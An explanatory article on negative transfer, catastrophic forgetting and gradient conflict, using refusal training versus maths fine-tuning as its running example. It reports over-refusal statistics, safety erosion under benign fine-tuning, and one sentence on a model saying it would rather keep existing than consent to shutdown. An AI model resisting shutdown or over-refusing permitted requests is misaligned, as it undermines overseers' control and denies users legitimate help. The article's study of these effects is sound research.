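# Negative transfer and gradient interference between tasks that share network parameters

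## What is negative transfer, and how does it differ from forgetting and gradient conflict?

In machine learning, negative transfer occurs when a model performs worse on one task because it was also trained on another. A task, or objective, consists of a dataset, such as a set of maths problems with worked solutions, and a loss or reward that training tries to improve. The opposite, positive transfer, is also common and is a large part of why people train one model on many tasks. Both occur because a neural network stores what it learns from every task in the same set of numbers, so an adjustment for one task can change the model's behavior on the others.

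Writers often confuse negative transfer with catastrophic forgetting and gradient conflict. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a later one. Gradient conflict occurs when the gradients of two tasks push shared parameters in conflicting directions at the same training step. Any of the three can happen without the other two.

For example, the developer of a chat model may want it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and also to solve maths problems. Refusal is an alignment objective, meaning one intended to make the model behave as its developers want, while maths is an ordinary skill. The developer may worry that training on maths will make the model refuse less reliably, or that training on refusal will make it worse at maths.

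### Why several tasks end up in the same weights

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. A small language model has a few billion of them. Training begins with a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of examples. The gradient of that loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A training step moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

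θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

The training rule doesn't reserve some parameters for refusing requests and others for arithmetic. Shared parameters are the weights that more than one task uses and changes, which include nearly all the weights in an ordinary language model. Developers accept this sharing partly because one model is cheaper to build and run than ten, and partly because sharing can improve performance. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared a small network trained on several related tasks at once with separate networks for each task. The tasks in the first network shared a hidden layer, a middle stage of the calculation that feeds every output. On simulated road images, adding eight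 side tasks, such as locating the road's edges, cut the error in predicting the steering direction by about 16% compared with the best single-task network, with no extra images.

### Joint and sequential training

In joint training, the model learns all its tasks during the same run. The usual goal is to minimize the sum of the tasks' losses over one set of parameters (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *PiKE*). A developer can put examples from every task into each batch, take the tasks in turn, or pick one at random for each step. Mixed batches performed best in Li and colleagues' comparisons on language models. With mixed batches, each step in training the chat model would follow a gradient that combines the refusal and maths tasks.

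Most chat models are trained sequentially, on one task after another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the typical order: pretraining on a huge body of text, sometimes more pretraining on a specialist field, then imitation of good answers, then training on human preferences. A company that buys or downloads the finished model may add another stage. Suppose the chat model has learned to refuse and now trains only on maths. Its steps follow θ ← θ − η∇L₂(θ), where L₂ is the maths loss. The refusal loss L₁ is not in that rule, so it can't correct the model if refusal declines. In a joint run, the decline would raise L₁ and usually enlarge its gradient, which would pull the model back.

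The order of training can also matter. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) trained models on pairs of tasks, one for safety and one for general capability, in both orders. Models forgot the first task more when it was the safety task, and later safety training left capabilities largely intact. Format may partly explain the asymmetry, since models forgot less of a safety task based on dialogue than of those based on question-answering.

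### SFT, RL and LoRA

Fine-tuning is training that continues after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses, which are split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss is the average over all tokens of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so every token counts equally. Heimann and Jacob (2026) point out in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* that final answers make up only about 5% of the solution tokens in GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths word problems. The other 95% of the training weight goes to the wording and reasoning around the answers, so training on maths also means training on a style of reply.

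In reinforcement fine-tuning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of copying example answers. A scoring system rates the responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from checking the final number in maths, but for refusals it more often comes from a second model trained to predict human judgments.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model still adds the correction to the old weights whatever the input, so an update learned from maths also applies when the model processes harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) note in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* that LoRA does not guarantee that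 safety is preserved.

### Three definitions

Measuring negative transfer requires comparing two trained models. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) define the transfer gain as performance on a target task after training on both the target task and a helper task, minus performance after training on the target task alone. Transfer is negative when the gain is below zero. For example, suppose the chat model scores 68% on a maths test after training on maths alone, but 64% after training from the same starting point on the same maths examples plus refusals. The transfer gain for maths is −4 points. The result depends on how heavily the developer weights the refusals, so Jiang and colleagues distinguish a weak form of negative transfer, which a better weight might avoid, from a strong form, which appears at every weight above zero.

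To measure forgetting, researchers compare one model's score on a first task before and after it trains on a second. *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal* (2025) did this with GSM8K and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, in both orders and without access to the earlier data during the later stage. Under ordinary SFT, the score on the first task fell by upwards of 16 to 24 points. Such a drop doesn't show what happened inside the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes the old knowledge as destroyed, but *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a contrary result by Kotha and colleagues, in which fine-tuning skewed how the model identified the task a prompt called for and left the underlying ability in place.

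Taken literally, the definition of negative transfer includes forgetting, since a model that has lost its refusals does worse on that task than one trained on refusals alone. A separate word for damage to an earlier task is still useful, because a developer can change the data mixture in a joint run, but in a sequential run the first task's data may no longer be in the mixture.

Gradient conflict can be measured during training, without a finished model. Two tasks' gradients conflict when their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is negative at the current parameters. For example, in a model with two parameters, a refusal gradient of (2, 1) and a maths gradient of (−1, 1) have a dot product of −2 + 1 = −1, so a small enough gradient descent step on the maths loss will raise the refusal loss. Researchers often divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients to get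 the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The result applies to one set of parameters and one batch of data, and its sign may have changed a few hundred steps later. Some papers, including *PiKE*, compare a task's gradient with the total gradient for all tasks instead of with one other task's.

### Each one without the others

Jiang and colleagues tested the common belief that gradient conflict causes negative transfer. They trained an image classifier on paintings or quick sketches, using pictures in other styles as helper data, and plotted transfer gain against the cosine similarity of the gradients. The correlation was weak, and in some cases the harm was worse when the gradients agreed closely. They argue that helper data can shift what the model fits away from the target's test images even when the gradients agree. *Multi-Task Learning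 for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) also lists data imbalance, separately from gradient interference, as a contributor to negative transfer. When one task has far more examples than another, it dominates the updates and the model learns too little about the smaller task.

Gradient conflict can also occur without negative transfer. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, acts like a helper task whose gradient may oppose the main task's. Yet it often improves results on new data by discouraging the model from memorizing its training examples. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) reports a similar result with real tasks. The researchers trained networks on one image-recognition task alongside randomly chosen sets of others. When gradients conflicted more, the loss behaved worse during training, but conflict had almost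 no correlation with accuracy on new images. When the main task was telling kinds of fish apart, the set of helper tasks with the least similar gradients gave the best accuracy.

These two experiments used image classifiers, and conflict may be more or less common elsewhere. In the pretraining of language models with up to a billion parameters, Li and colleagues seldom saw cosines below −0.1 between languages, and cosines between different kinds of English text were mostly positive. None of those tasks involved refusing a user's request, so the figures are weak evidence about refusals.

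Forgetting can start without conflict because a model that has just finished its refusal training is near a low point of the refusal loss. The refusal gradient there is close to zero, so the maths gradient has almost nothing to oppose on the first step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how damage can follow anyway. The first maths gradient may be nearly at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the maths loss can then bend training toward them.

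In the chat model's case, one set of experiments measured forgetting and negative transfer separately. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, first on safety examples and then on 5,000 GSM8K problems. After plain SFT on the maths, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful test requests, so it had forgotten many of its refusals. When the maths stage also included 250 stored safety examples and a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier outputs on them, it complied with only 0.5%. This second model scored 22.0% on maths, while plain SFT scored 24.8%, as well as any run. The difference would be slight negative transfer, but on 500 test problems it is only about one standard error. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for fine-tuning language models, also suggests that safety examples cause little negative transfer in joint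 training, since removing them from its SFT mixture left most other skills about the same.

### Spread, erosion and how to measure them

Training the chat model on something else can weaken its refusals, leave them unchanged, or make them spread. Refusals spread when training on one behavior shifts others in the same direction, so that a model trained to refuse one sort of request starts refusing more sorts, whether or not that was intended.

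The most common measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compute it on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set covering subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. A second language model, trained to judge the answers, labels each one harmful or safe. Alssum and colleagues used a different judge and averaged over three other sets of requests, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

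A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so careful studies also report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. The test requests look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed example refusals while Mistral-7B, an open language model, learned three unrelated tasks. This lowered its attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points from its starting value, but raised its over-refusal rate by 53.4 points.

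Some studies report the refusal rate on harmful requests directly. This rate and the attack success rate may not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a vague or useless answer that a judge labels safe.

Heimann and Jacob ran almost the same experiment as in the chat model example. They used SFT and LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that already refused most harmful requests, on GSM8K. Its maths accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. That is erosion, but its refusal rate for harmless requests also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two refusal rates, which roughly measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, shrank by only 2 points, so most of the change was a general drop in refusals.

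The same paper reports a case where training on maths barely weakened safety. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small chat model, still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca with the same recipe. Both datasets are harmless, so a dataset's harmlessness alone does not predict how much it will erode safety. The timing of safety training may also matter. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) placed it between pretraining and the later stages, and the gain in safety persisted through SFT and then RL on general data.

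López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) give an example of spread in *Safety for Whom?*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. Refusal of such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Although the training covered only politics, the average share of unsafe answers on three broader sets of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, and refusal of safe requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, adding closely matched pairs of requests to the training data, one to refuse and one to answer, narrowed the spread. On new pairs, refusal of the acceptable requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell slightly, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

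## How does a training step for one task change another?

Erosion and spread build up over thousands of training steps, but a single step is enough to show how one task affects another. Suppose the chat model takes a training step on maths (task A), which may affect its refusals (task B). The two tasks have losses L_A and L_B, with gradients g_A and g_B at the current parameters θ. The step moves the parameters to θ − ηg_A, and its effect on refusals is the resulting change in L_B.

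### Expanding the other task's loss

A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. For a small move δ in the parameters,

L_B(θ + δ) ≈ L_B(θ) + g_B·δ + ½ δᵀH_Bδ

where H_B, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that gives how fast each entry of g_B changes as each parameter moves. Putting in the maths step, δ = −ηg_A, gives

L_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η g_A·g_B + (η²/2) g_Aᵀ H_B g_A

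To first order, a gradient descent step on a batch containing only maths changes the refusal loss by −η g_A·g_B, where η is the learning rate and g_A and g_B are the gradients of the maths and refusal losses. The refusal loss therefore falls when the dot product is positive and rises when it is negative, meaning the gradients conflict.

The last term depends on how sharply the refusal loss curves along the direction of the maths step, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Just after refusal training, L_B curves upward in most directions, so the term usually raises the refusal loss whichever way the maths step goes. For example, if g_A·g_B = 2 and g_AᵀH_Bg_A = 500, then at η = 0.001 the first-order effect lowers the refusal loss by 0.002 and curvature raises it by only 0.00025. At η = 0.01, the first-order effect lowers it by 0.02 but curvature raises it by 0.025, so the step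 increases the refusal loss even though the gradients have a positive dot product.

When task B's gradient, g_B, is almost zero, as it is just after refusal training, curvature determines how the step affects task B. For this case, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives a loss of safety that grows with the fourth power of training time.

The Taylor expansion of the loss is fairly accurate for a single training step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, used it to estimate how much each training text contributed to a model's improvement. On GPT-2, a small early language model, the first-order estimate of the loss change was generally within 10% of the true value, and adding the curvature term brought the error below 4%. The curvature term also accounts for interactions between examples in the same batch, so ten near-copies of a text contribute less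 than ten times what one contributes.

### Conflict and unequal size

In a joint run, the batch contains both tasks and the step follows the summed gradient, g_A + g_B. For example, a model with two parameters might have g_A = (1, 2) for maths and g_B = (2, −2) for refusal. These gradients conflict because their dot product is 2 − 4 = −2 (a cosine of about −0.32), so a small step on maths alone, with learning rate η, would raise the refusal loss by about 2η. But the summed gradient is (3, 0), and a small descent step using it lowers both losses.

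If the developer summed the refusal loss over ten tokens instead of averaging it, g_B would be ten times larger. The cosine between the two gradients would stay the same, but the joint step would now raise the maths loss.

| | Similar sizes | B ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| g_A | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| g_B | (2, −2) | (20, −20) |
| Dot product | −2 | −20 |
| Cosine | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Summed gradient | (3, 0) | (21, −18) |
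| First-order change in maths loss | −3η | +15η |
| First-order change in refusal loss | −6η | −780η |

The general rule comes from putting δ = −η(g_A + g_B) into the expansion of L_A. The first-order change is −η(‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_B), where ‖g_A‖ is the length of g_A, so the joint step harms task A when

‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_B < 0

The dot product equals ‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ times the cosine, so the condition becomes cosine < −‖g_A‖/‖g_B‖. A cosine can't go below −1, so harm requires both a negative cosine and a g_B longer than g_A. In the example, the refusal gradient would have to be about 3.2 times as long as the maths gradient. It is 1.3 times as long before scaling, so multiplying it by anything over 2.5 causes harm.

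The two first-order changes add up to −η‖g_A + g_B‖², which is never positive. To first order, a joint step therefore can't raise the total loss, and any harm to one task comes with a larger gain on the other. Accordingly, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) say in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that gradient conflict is not detrimental on its own. In sequential training, a step can raise the total loss even to first order, because it follows g_A alone.

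Mueller and colleagues use "directional conflict" for a wide angle between gradients and "magnitude conflict" for a large difference in their lengths. They say that directional conflict prevents any single direction from improving all the tasks. With two tasks, this is strictly true only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For example, the step along (3, 0) improved both tasks even though the cosine between their gradients was −0.32.

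Yu and colleagues compare the sizes of two gradients with 2‖g_A‖‖g_B‖/(‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖²), which is 1 when the gradients are equally long and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other. In the example, it falls from 0.97 to 0.16 when g_B grows tenfold. A developer can adjust this value without changing the data, because multiplying a task's loss by a weight multiplies its gradient by the same weight. In the right-hand column, any weight below 0.25 on the refusal loss would stop the harm to maths.

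Yu and colleagues add high curvature to conflicting gradient directions and unequal gradient sizes, and call the three conditions the "tragic triad". Where the loss curves steeply upward, a first-order estimate of a training step's effect overstates the gain on the task with the larger gradient and understates the damage to the other. On a two-parameter problem shaped like two crossing valleys, ordinary training stalled at a point that met all three conditions. Their remedy addresses the conflict in direction by projecting out the part of each gradient that opposes the other.

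### Where the overlap comes from

The gradients from a maths problem and a request for help with fraud overlap even though the two have few words in common. The reason is easiest to see in a linear layer, the basic building block of a language model. The layer multiplies a list of input activations a by a weight matrix W and passes the result, s = Wa, to the next stage. Let e be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then eᵢaⱼ, the error at output i times the activation at input j.

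Take one token from each of two texts, with activations a and a′ and error signals e and e′. The dot product of their gradients is the sum of eᵢaⱼe′ᵢa′ⱼ over all the weights, which factors into

(a·a′)(e·e′)

For example, activations of (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a dot product of 4, and errors of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) have a dot product of −0.5. The gradients' dot product is the product of these two numbers, −2. Wang and colleagues used this factoring to compute every pair's gradient dot product from quantities that ordinary training already computes.

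Two tokens interfere only if the layer receives similar activations for both and training pushes the layer's outputs in opposite directions. If the activations are orthogonal, the interaction is zero, even if training pushes the outputs in opposite directions.

The first word of a reply should be "Sorry" if the request is about killing a neighbour and "Sure" if it is about killing a computer process. At the model's last layer, the error for each word is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if the word is correct. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 for both requests, the errors for "Sorry" and "Sure" are (−0.5, 0.5) for the harmful request and (0.5, −0.5) for the harmless one, and their dot product is −0.5. The two requests probably produce similar activations because they share most of their words, so a training step that teaches the refusal makes the model less likely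 to answer the harmless request. The errors for two harmful requests would have a dot product of +0.5, and training the model to refuse one would make it more likely to refuse the other.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to over-refusal, following only the first token of the reply to keep the mathematics manageable. The factoring also suggests why closely matched pairs narrowed the spread of refusals in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment. If the errors for the two requests in a pair are e and −e, the summed gradient has entries eᵢ(aⱼ − a′ⱼ). The shared part of the two requests' activations cancels, so the update depends only on how the activations differ.

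A layer's gradient on a text is the sum, over the text's tokens, of the outer product of the error and the input activation. The dot product between two texts' gradients therefore adds up activation similarity times error similarity over every layer and every pair of tokens, one from each text. Two texts of 500 tokens each have 250,000 pairs per layer.

Wang and colleagues tested whether training on one text can affect a model's loss on another with different wording. They had GPT-4 rewrite training texts to varying degrees, up to a new text on a similar topic. For example, a Wikipedia passage about a band's new line-up became a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. For each version, they ranked about 320,000 training texts by their effect on the model's loss on that version. For the similar-topic versions, the originals ranked about 146th on average, compared with around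 20,900th when ranked by shared words.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found that how training on one text affects a model's response to another depends on the model's size. They looked for the pretraining texts that did most to make a model say, when asked to consent to being shut down, that it would rather continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts all shared short phrases with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion, the top 20 included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks the crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst. Larger models seem to give similar activations to texts with similar meanings, so tasks that barely affect each other in a small model may affect each other more in a large one.

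The same researchers found that a training text had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the reverse order. The factoring could explain this. A token's activations reflect the text before it, and its error depends on the text to be predicted, so swapping the two halves of a statement breaks the match.

Which tasks overlap also depends on how the training method weights responses. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) models each response's gradient as a direction common to all responses plus a part specific to the task. SFT averages these gradients equally, so the common direction remains, and even unrelated tasks have gradients with positive cosine similarity. Some RL methods compare several responses to a prompt and give them weights that sum to zero, which cancels the common direction. On this account, SFT on one task almost always affects the others, sometimes helpfully, while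 RL mostly does not. When two rewards score the same responses, the covariance between the rewards corresponds to the dot product between task gradients.

### The neural tangent kernel and influence functions

The dot product of two inputs' loss gradients depends on both how closely the network links the inputs and how wrong its current outputs are. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) isolate the link by measuring how much the output for one input would change if training nudged the output for another. This equals the dot product of the two outputs' gradients, divided by the squared length of the nudged output's gradient. The measure isn't symmetric, because an output with a short gradient needs a larger change in the weights for the same nudge, which changes the outputs for other inputs more.

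The neural tangent kernel is the table of such dot products, without the division, for every pair of inputs. In terms of the kernel, a training step on input x changes the network's outputs on another input x′ by approximately

−η × K(x′, x) × (error on x)

An example that the model has already learned has little effect on its outputs because the error factor is small. If the model gives the target "Sorry" a probability of 0.99, the error is close to zero and the step hardly changes the model, even if the kernel links that request to thousands of others.

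Influence functions, the tool that Grosse and colleagues used, estimate a longer-term effect. They approximate how the finished model would differ if one more example had been in the training data. The formula is again a product of two gradients, but with the inverse of the whole training loss's Hessian between them:

influence of example m on a measurement f ≈ −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_m

The inverse Hessian shrinks the contribution of directions in which the training loss rises steeply, because the rest of the data would pull the model back along them. It enlarges the contribution of flat directions, where there is no such pull. The formula assumes that the network has been trained to a minimum, which developers rarely do with large networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a modified version that describes changes close to the trained model, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations of what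 a network has learned.

### Limits of a measured gradient

Researchers estimate gradients from batches of examples, and random differences between batches distort the cosine between two tasks' gradients. If the noise in the two gradients is independent, their dot product is still right on average, but the noise makes both gradients longer, which pulls the cosine toward zero. If each measured gradient were three times as long as the true one, a true cosine of −0.32 would appear as about −0.036, and a researcher might conclude that the tasks were unrelated.

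The optimizer can also change how a step for one task affects another. Most developers train language models with Adam or a close relative. Adam steps along a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum, with each entry divided by the typical recent size of that gradient entry, rather than along the raw gradient. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first-order effect on a task is then the dot product of that task's gradient with this rescaled momentum. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives the same formula for crediting training data.

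Adam's rescaling of each parameter's step can by itself reverse the predicted effect on another task. In the earlier example, suppose recent gradients have been four times as large for the second parameter as for the first. Ignoring momentum, Adam would turn the maths gradient (1, 2) into a step along (1, 0.5). The dot product with g_B = (2, −2) would then be +1 instead of −2, so a step that seemed to harm refusals would help them. Conversely, in a synthetic two-task problem that Liu and colleagues constructed, Adam raised the loss of a task whose gradient agreed with the intended direction.

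Momentum further weakens the current gradient's effect on the update. At the usual setting, the current gradient supplies only a tenth of Adam's running average, and earlier steps supply the rest. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that the combined direction of the current task gradients plays only a marginal part in the actual update.

The cosine between two tasks' gradients also depends on how the network is parameterized. If we replace the second parameter with one that has half the effect per unit and double its value, the network computes the same function, but the second entry of every gradient halves. The two gradients become (1, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine changes from −0.32 to +0.32. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which rescale a step by its effect on the network's outputs, would remove this dependence. LoRA also changes the parameterization,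 so a cosine measured on its low-rank matrices may not match one measured on the full weights.

A single gradient cosine for the whole model can hide local conflict, since dot products of −5 in one layer and +5 in another sum to zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tracked the cosine between maths and question-answering gradients during joint RL. The cosine stayed near zero throughout, yet maths performance later dropped. Splitting the gradients by module suggested that the interference was localized, though the paper treats this evidence only as a hint because it describes gradients at single moments.

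A lower training loss does not guarantee better predictions on new examples. Mueller and colleagues trained a classifier on half of a set of clothing images, together with either the other half or a copy of that half with shuffled labels. The correctly labeled images improved test accuracy, and those with shuffled labels reduced it. Both effects were visible while the training loss was still over a thousand times its final value, and models with the same training loss differed in test accuracy. Computing g_B on held-out examples, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem because the expansion then estimates the change in held-out loss.

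The effect of one task's training step on another task can change sign during training. Wang and colleagues tracked how different kinds of text affected GPT-2's loss on a passage of maths. General web pages lowered the loss for the first few iterations, soon began to raise it, and then had almost no effect. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found that influence changed sign in a toy model as it moved from one stage of learning to the next, and shifted at known stages of development in language models.

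Fine-tuning may be more predictable because it starts from a model that has already learned most of what it will use. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested fine-tuning on 14 language tasks and found that it often behaved as if the kernel were fixed when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but that its directional structure stays very stable. The paper argues that a kernel measured at the start can therefore be used in place of later ones.

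Even with a stable kernel, the interaction can change sign because the errors keep changing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the similarity between examples stayed fairly constant during training while the error term evolved. In the chat model, a harmless request that the model already answers confidently has almost no error at first, so its gradient shows no conflict with refusal training. As refusals spread to that request, its error grows and its gradient starts to conflict with refusal training, which the first measurement could not have detected.

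## When does learning a new task erase an old one?

Researchers first showed how severe catastrophic forgetting can be around 1990, when psychologists were using small neural networks as models of human memory.

### The first experiments

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on addition in two stages, as French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the field's first decade. The network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 4 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly, then trained only on the 17 that include a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. Performance dropped at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

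McCloskey and Cohen also used a neural network to repeat a 1959 study in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first pairs gradually, but the network forgot them abruptly. When it trained on both lists together, it learned both. The network therefore had enough capacity for both lists, and it forgot the first because it trained on them one after the other.

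Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained networks on items one after another and tested what they retained. New learning quickly erased well-learned items. The networks' ability to tell trained items from new ones also declined, or rose and fell, as they learned more. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with memories learned in advance, but none solved these problems.

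The early studies used a strict test that counted a pattern as forgotten if any output was off by more than 0.5. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old patterns. Networks that had failed the strict test completely often relearned very quickly, so the weights must have kept much of the old knowledge. Later studies found cases where networks lost more of that knowledge.

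Most early remedies tried to reduce the overlap between the hidden activations that different inputs produce. French's method slightly raised the activity of the busiest hidden units and lowered the rest, so that each input relied on fewer units. This reduced forgetting when there were not too many inputs to learn. But networks with sparse activations generalized less well to new examples, because generalization depends on the same overlap.

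### A worked example with two inputs

Overlap doesn't always cause forgetting. We can see this in a model with no hidden units, whose output is w·x, where w is its weight vector and x is the input. The old task is a single input x₁ and the new task is a single input x₂, both of length 1. Their overlap is their dot product c, a number from 0 to 1. The correct output for both is 1, and the weights start at zero.

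The smallest change that fits x₁ sets w = x₁, since x₁·x₁ = 1. The output on x₂ is then x₁·x₂ = c, which is too low by 1 − c. The smallest change that corrects it adds (1 − c)x₂ to the weights. Gradient descent on x₂ alone ends at the same place, because the gradient always lies along x₂. The output on x₁ is now

(x₁ + (1 − c)x₂)·x₁ = 1 + c(1 − c)

so the model has gone from no error on x₁ to an error of c(1 − c). This is the overlap between the inputs times the error that the model still had to correct on the new one. With no overlap, training on x₂ can't affect x₁. With complete overlap, the model already gets x₂ right and has nothing to learn. The damage peaks at 0.25 when c = 0.5.

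If the correct output for x₂ is −1 instead, the model has to lower its output by 1 + c, and the error on x₁ becomes c(1 + c).

| Overlap c | Error on x₁ when x₂ should give 1 | Error on x₁ when x₂ should give −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

When two tasks require opposite answers, more overlap always means more forgetting. In the chat model, two harmful requests resemble the case in the middle column, while a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording resemble the case in the right-hand column.

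### Networks that learn their own features

In the example, the overlap c is fixed. In a network with hidden layers, training can change how much two tasks overlap, because it changes the features, meaning the activations the hidden units compute from the input. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) analyzes a case simple enough to solve. A "teacher" is a fixed network that supplies the correct outputs, and a "student" is a network trained to match it. The student had two hidden units and learned from two teachers in turn, each with one hidden unit. The two tasks shared the student's input-to-hidden weights but had separate output weights, so the student could in principle match both teachers perfectly.

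Task similarity was the overlap V between the teachers' input weights, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of V, as Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had found earlier in image classifiers. When the teachers were identical, the student's error on the old task rose quickly after the switch but then fell again. Students also learned the second task faster at first when their teachers were more similar, but they stopped improving before they had fully learned it unless the teachers were nearly unrelated.

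Lee and colleagues then studied feature similarity and readout similarity separately. Tasks have similar features when they need the same information from the input, and similar readouts when they combine features into an answer in the same way. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is above 4 can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can share a readout. In simulations with many hidden units, high readout similarity made forgetting start faster than high feature similarity did. For a given total of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal. Peak forgetting was lowest with unrelated features and identical readouts, while long-run forgetting was lowest when the tasks matched in both.

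The follow-up paper, *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022), explains forgetting in terms of the student's two hidden units. After the first task, one unit had specialized and the other was almost idle. A very similar second task made the student reuse the specialized unit, which did little harm because that unit was already nearly right. An unrelated task made it use the idle unit and leave the specialized one mostly unchanged. With a moderately similar task, the student turned the specialized unit partway toward the new teacher, which damaged performance on the old task, and used the idle unit to make up the difference.

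They found a similar pattern in a two-layer classifier of clothing images by switching off one hidden unit at a time and measuring how much the error rose. After the first task, the error depended mostly on one or two units, and the same units tended to matter for the second task when the two tasks were more alike. Both settings used small networks, and the paper leaves open whether larger ones make the same trade-off between groups of units.

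### Why theories of similarity disagree

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each task has its own list of correct weights, w₁ or w₂, and the inputs are random numbers from the same distribution. With n examples per task, p parameters and r = 1 − n/p, the expected forgetting after two tasks, without noise in the data, is

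(n/p)‖w₂ − w₁‖² − r(n/p)‖w₁‖²

The distance ‖w₂ − w₁‖² measures how different the tasks are, so less similar tasks always cause more forgetting, with no peak at intermediate similarity. The second term is negative because training on a similar second task can improve performance on the first.

With four tasks, making two of them less alike can reduce measured forgetting rather than increase it. Lin and colleagues took two tasks with the same features, followed by two with unrelated features, and varied the distance between the first two. The weight on that distance is proportional to r³ + r² − r, so forgetting falls as the distance grows when r is below about 0.62. This happens because forgetting is defined as the final error on a task minus the error just after learning it. A very different first task leaves the model worse at the second task immediately after training on it, so later tasks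 have less to erase. The model's final error, averaged over all the tasks, still rises as tasks become less alike.

The pattern also appeared when Lin and colleagues trained a small image classifier to decide whether a handwritten digit belonged to a chosen set. With two tasks, forgetting fell as the sets overlapped more, but with four tasks, it rose as the first two sets overlapped more.

In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) studied training that passes over each task's data once. They derived upper bounds on forgetting rather than exact values, for convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. These bounds never decrease as the distance between two tasks' best weights grows. Cao, Cheng and Shen acknowledge that such bounds can't capture the rises and falls in forgetting that the other analyses found.

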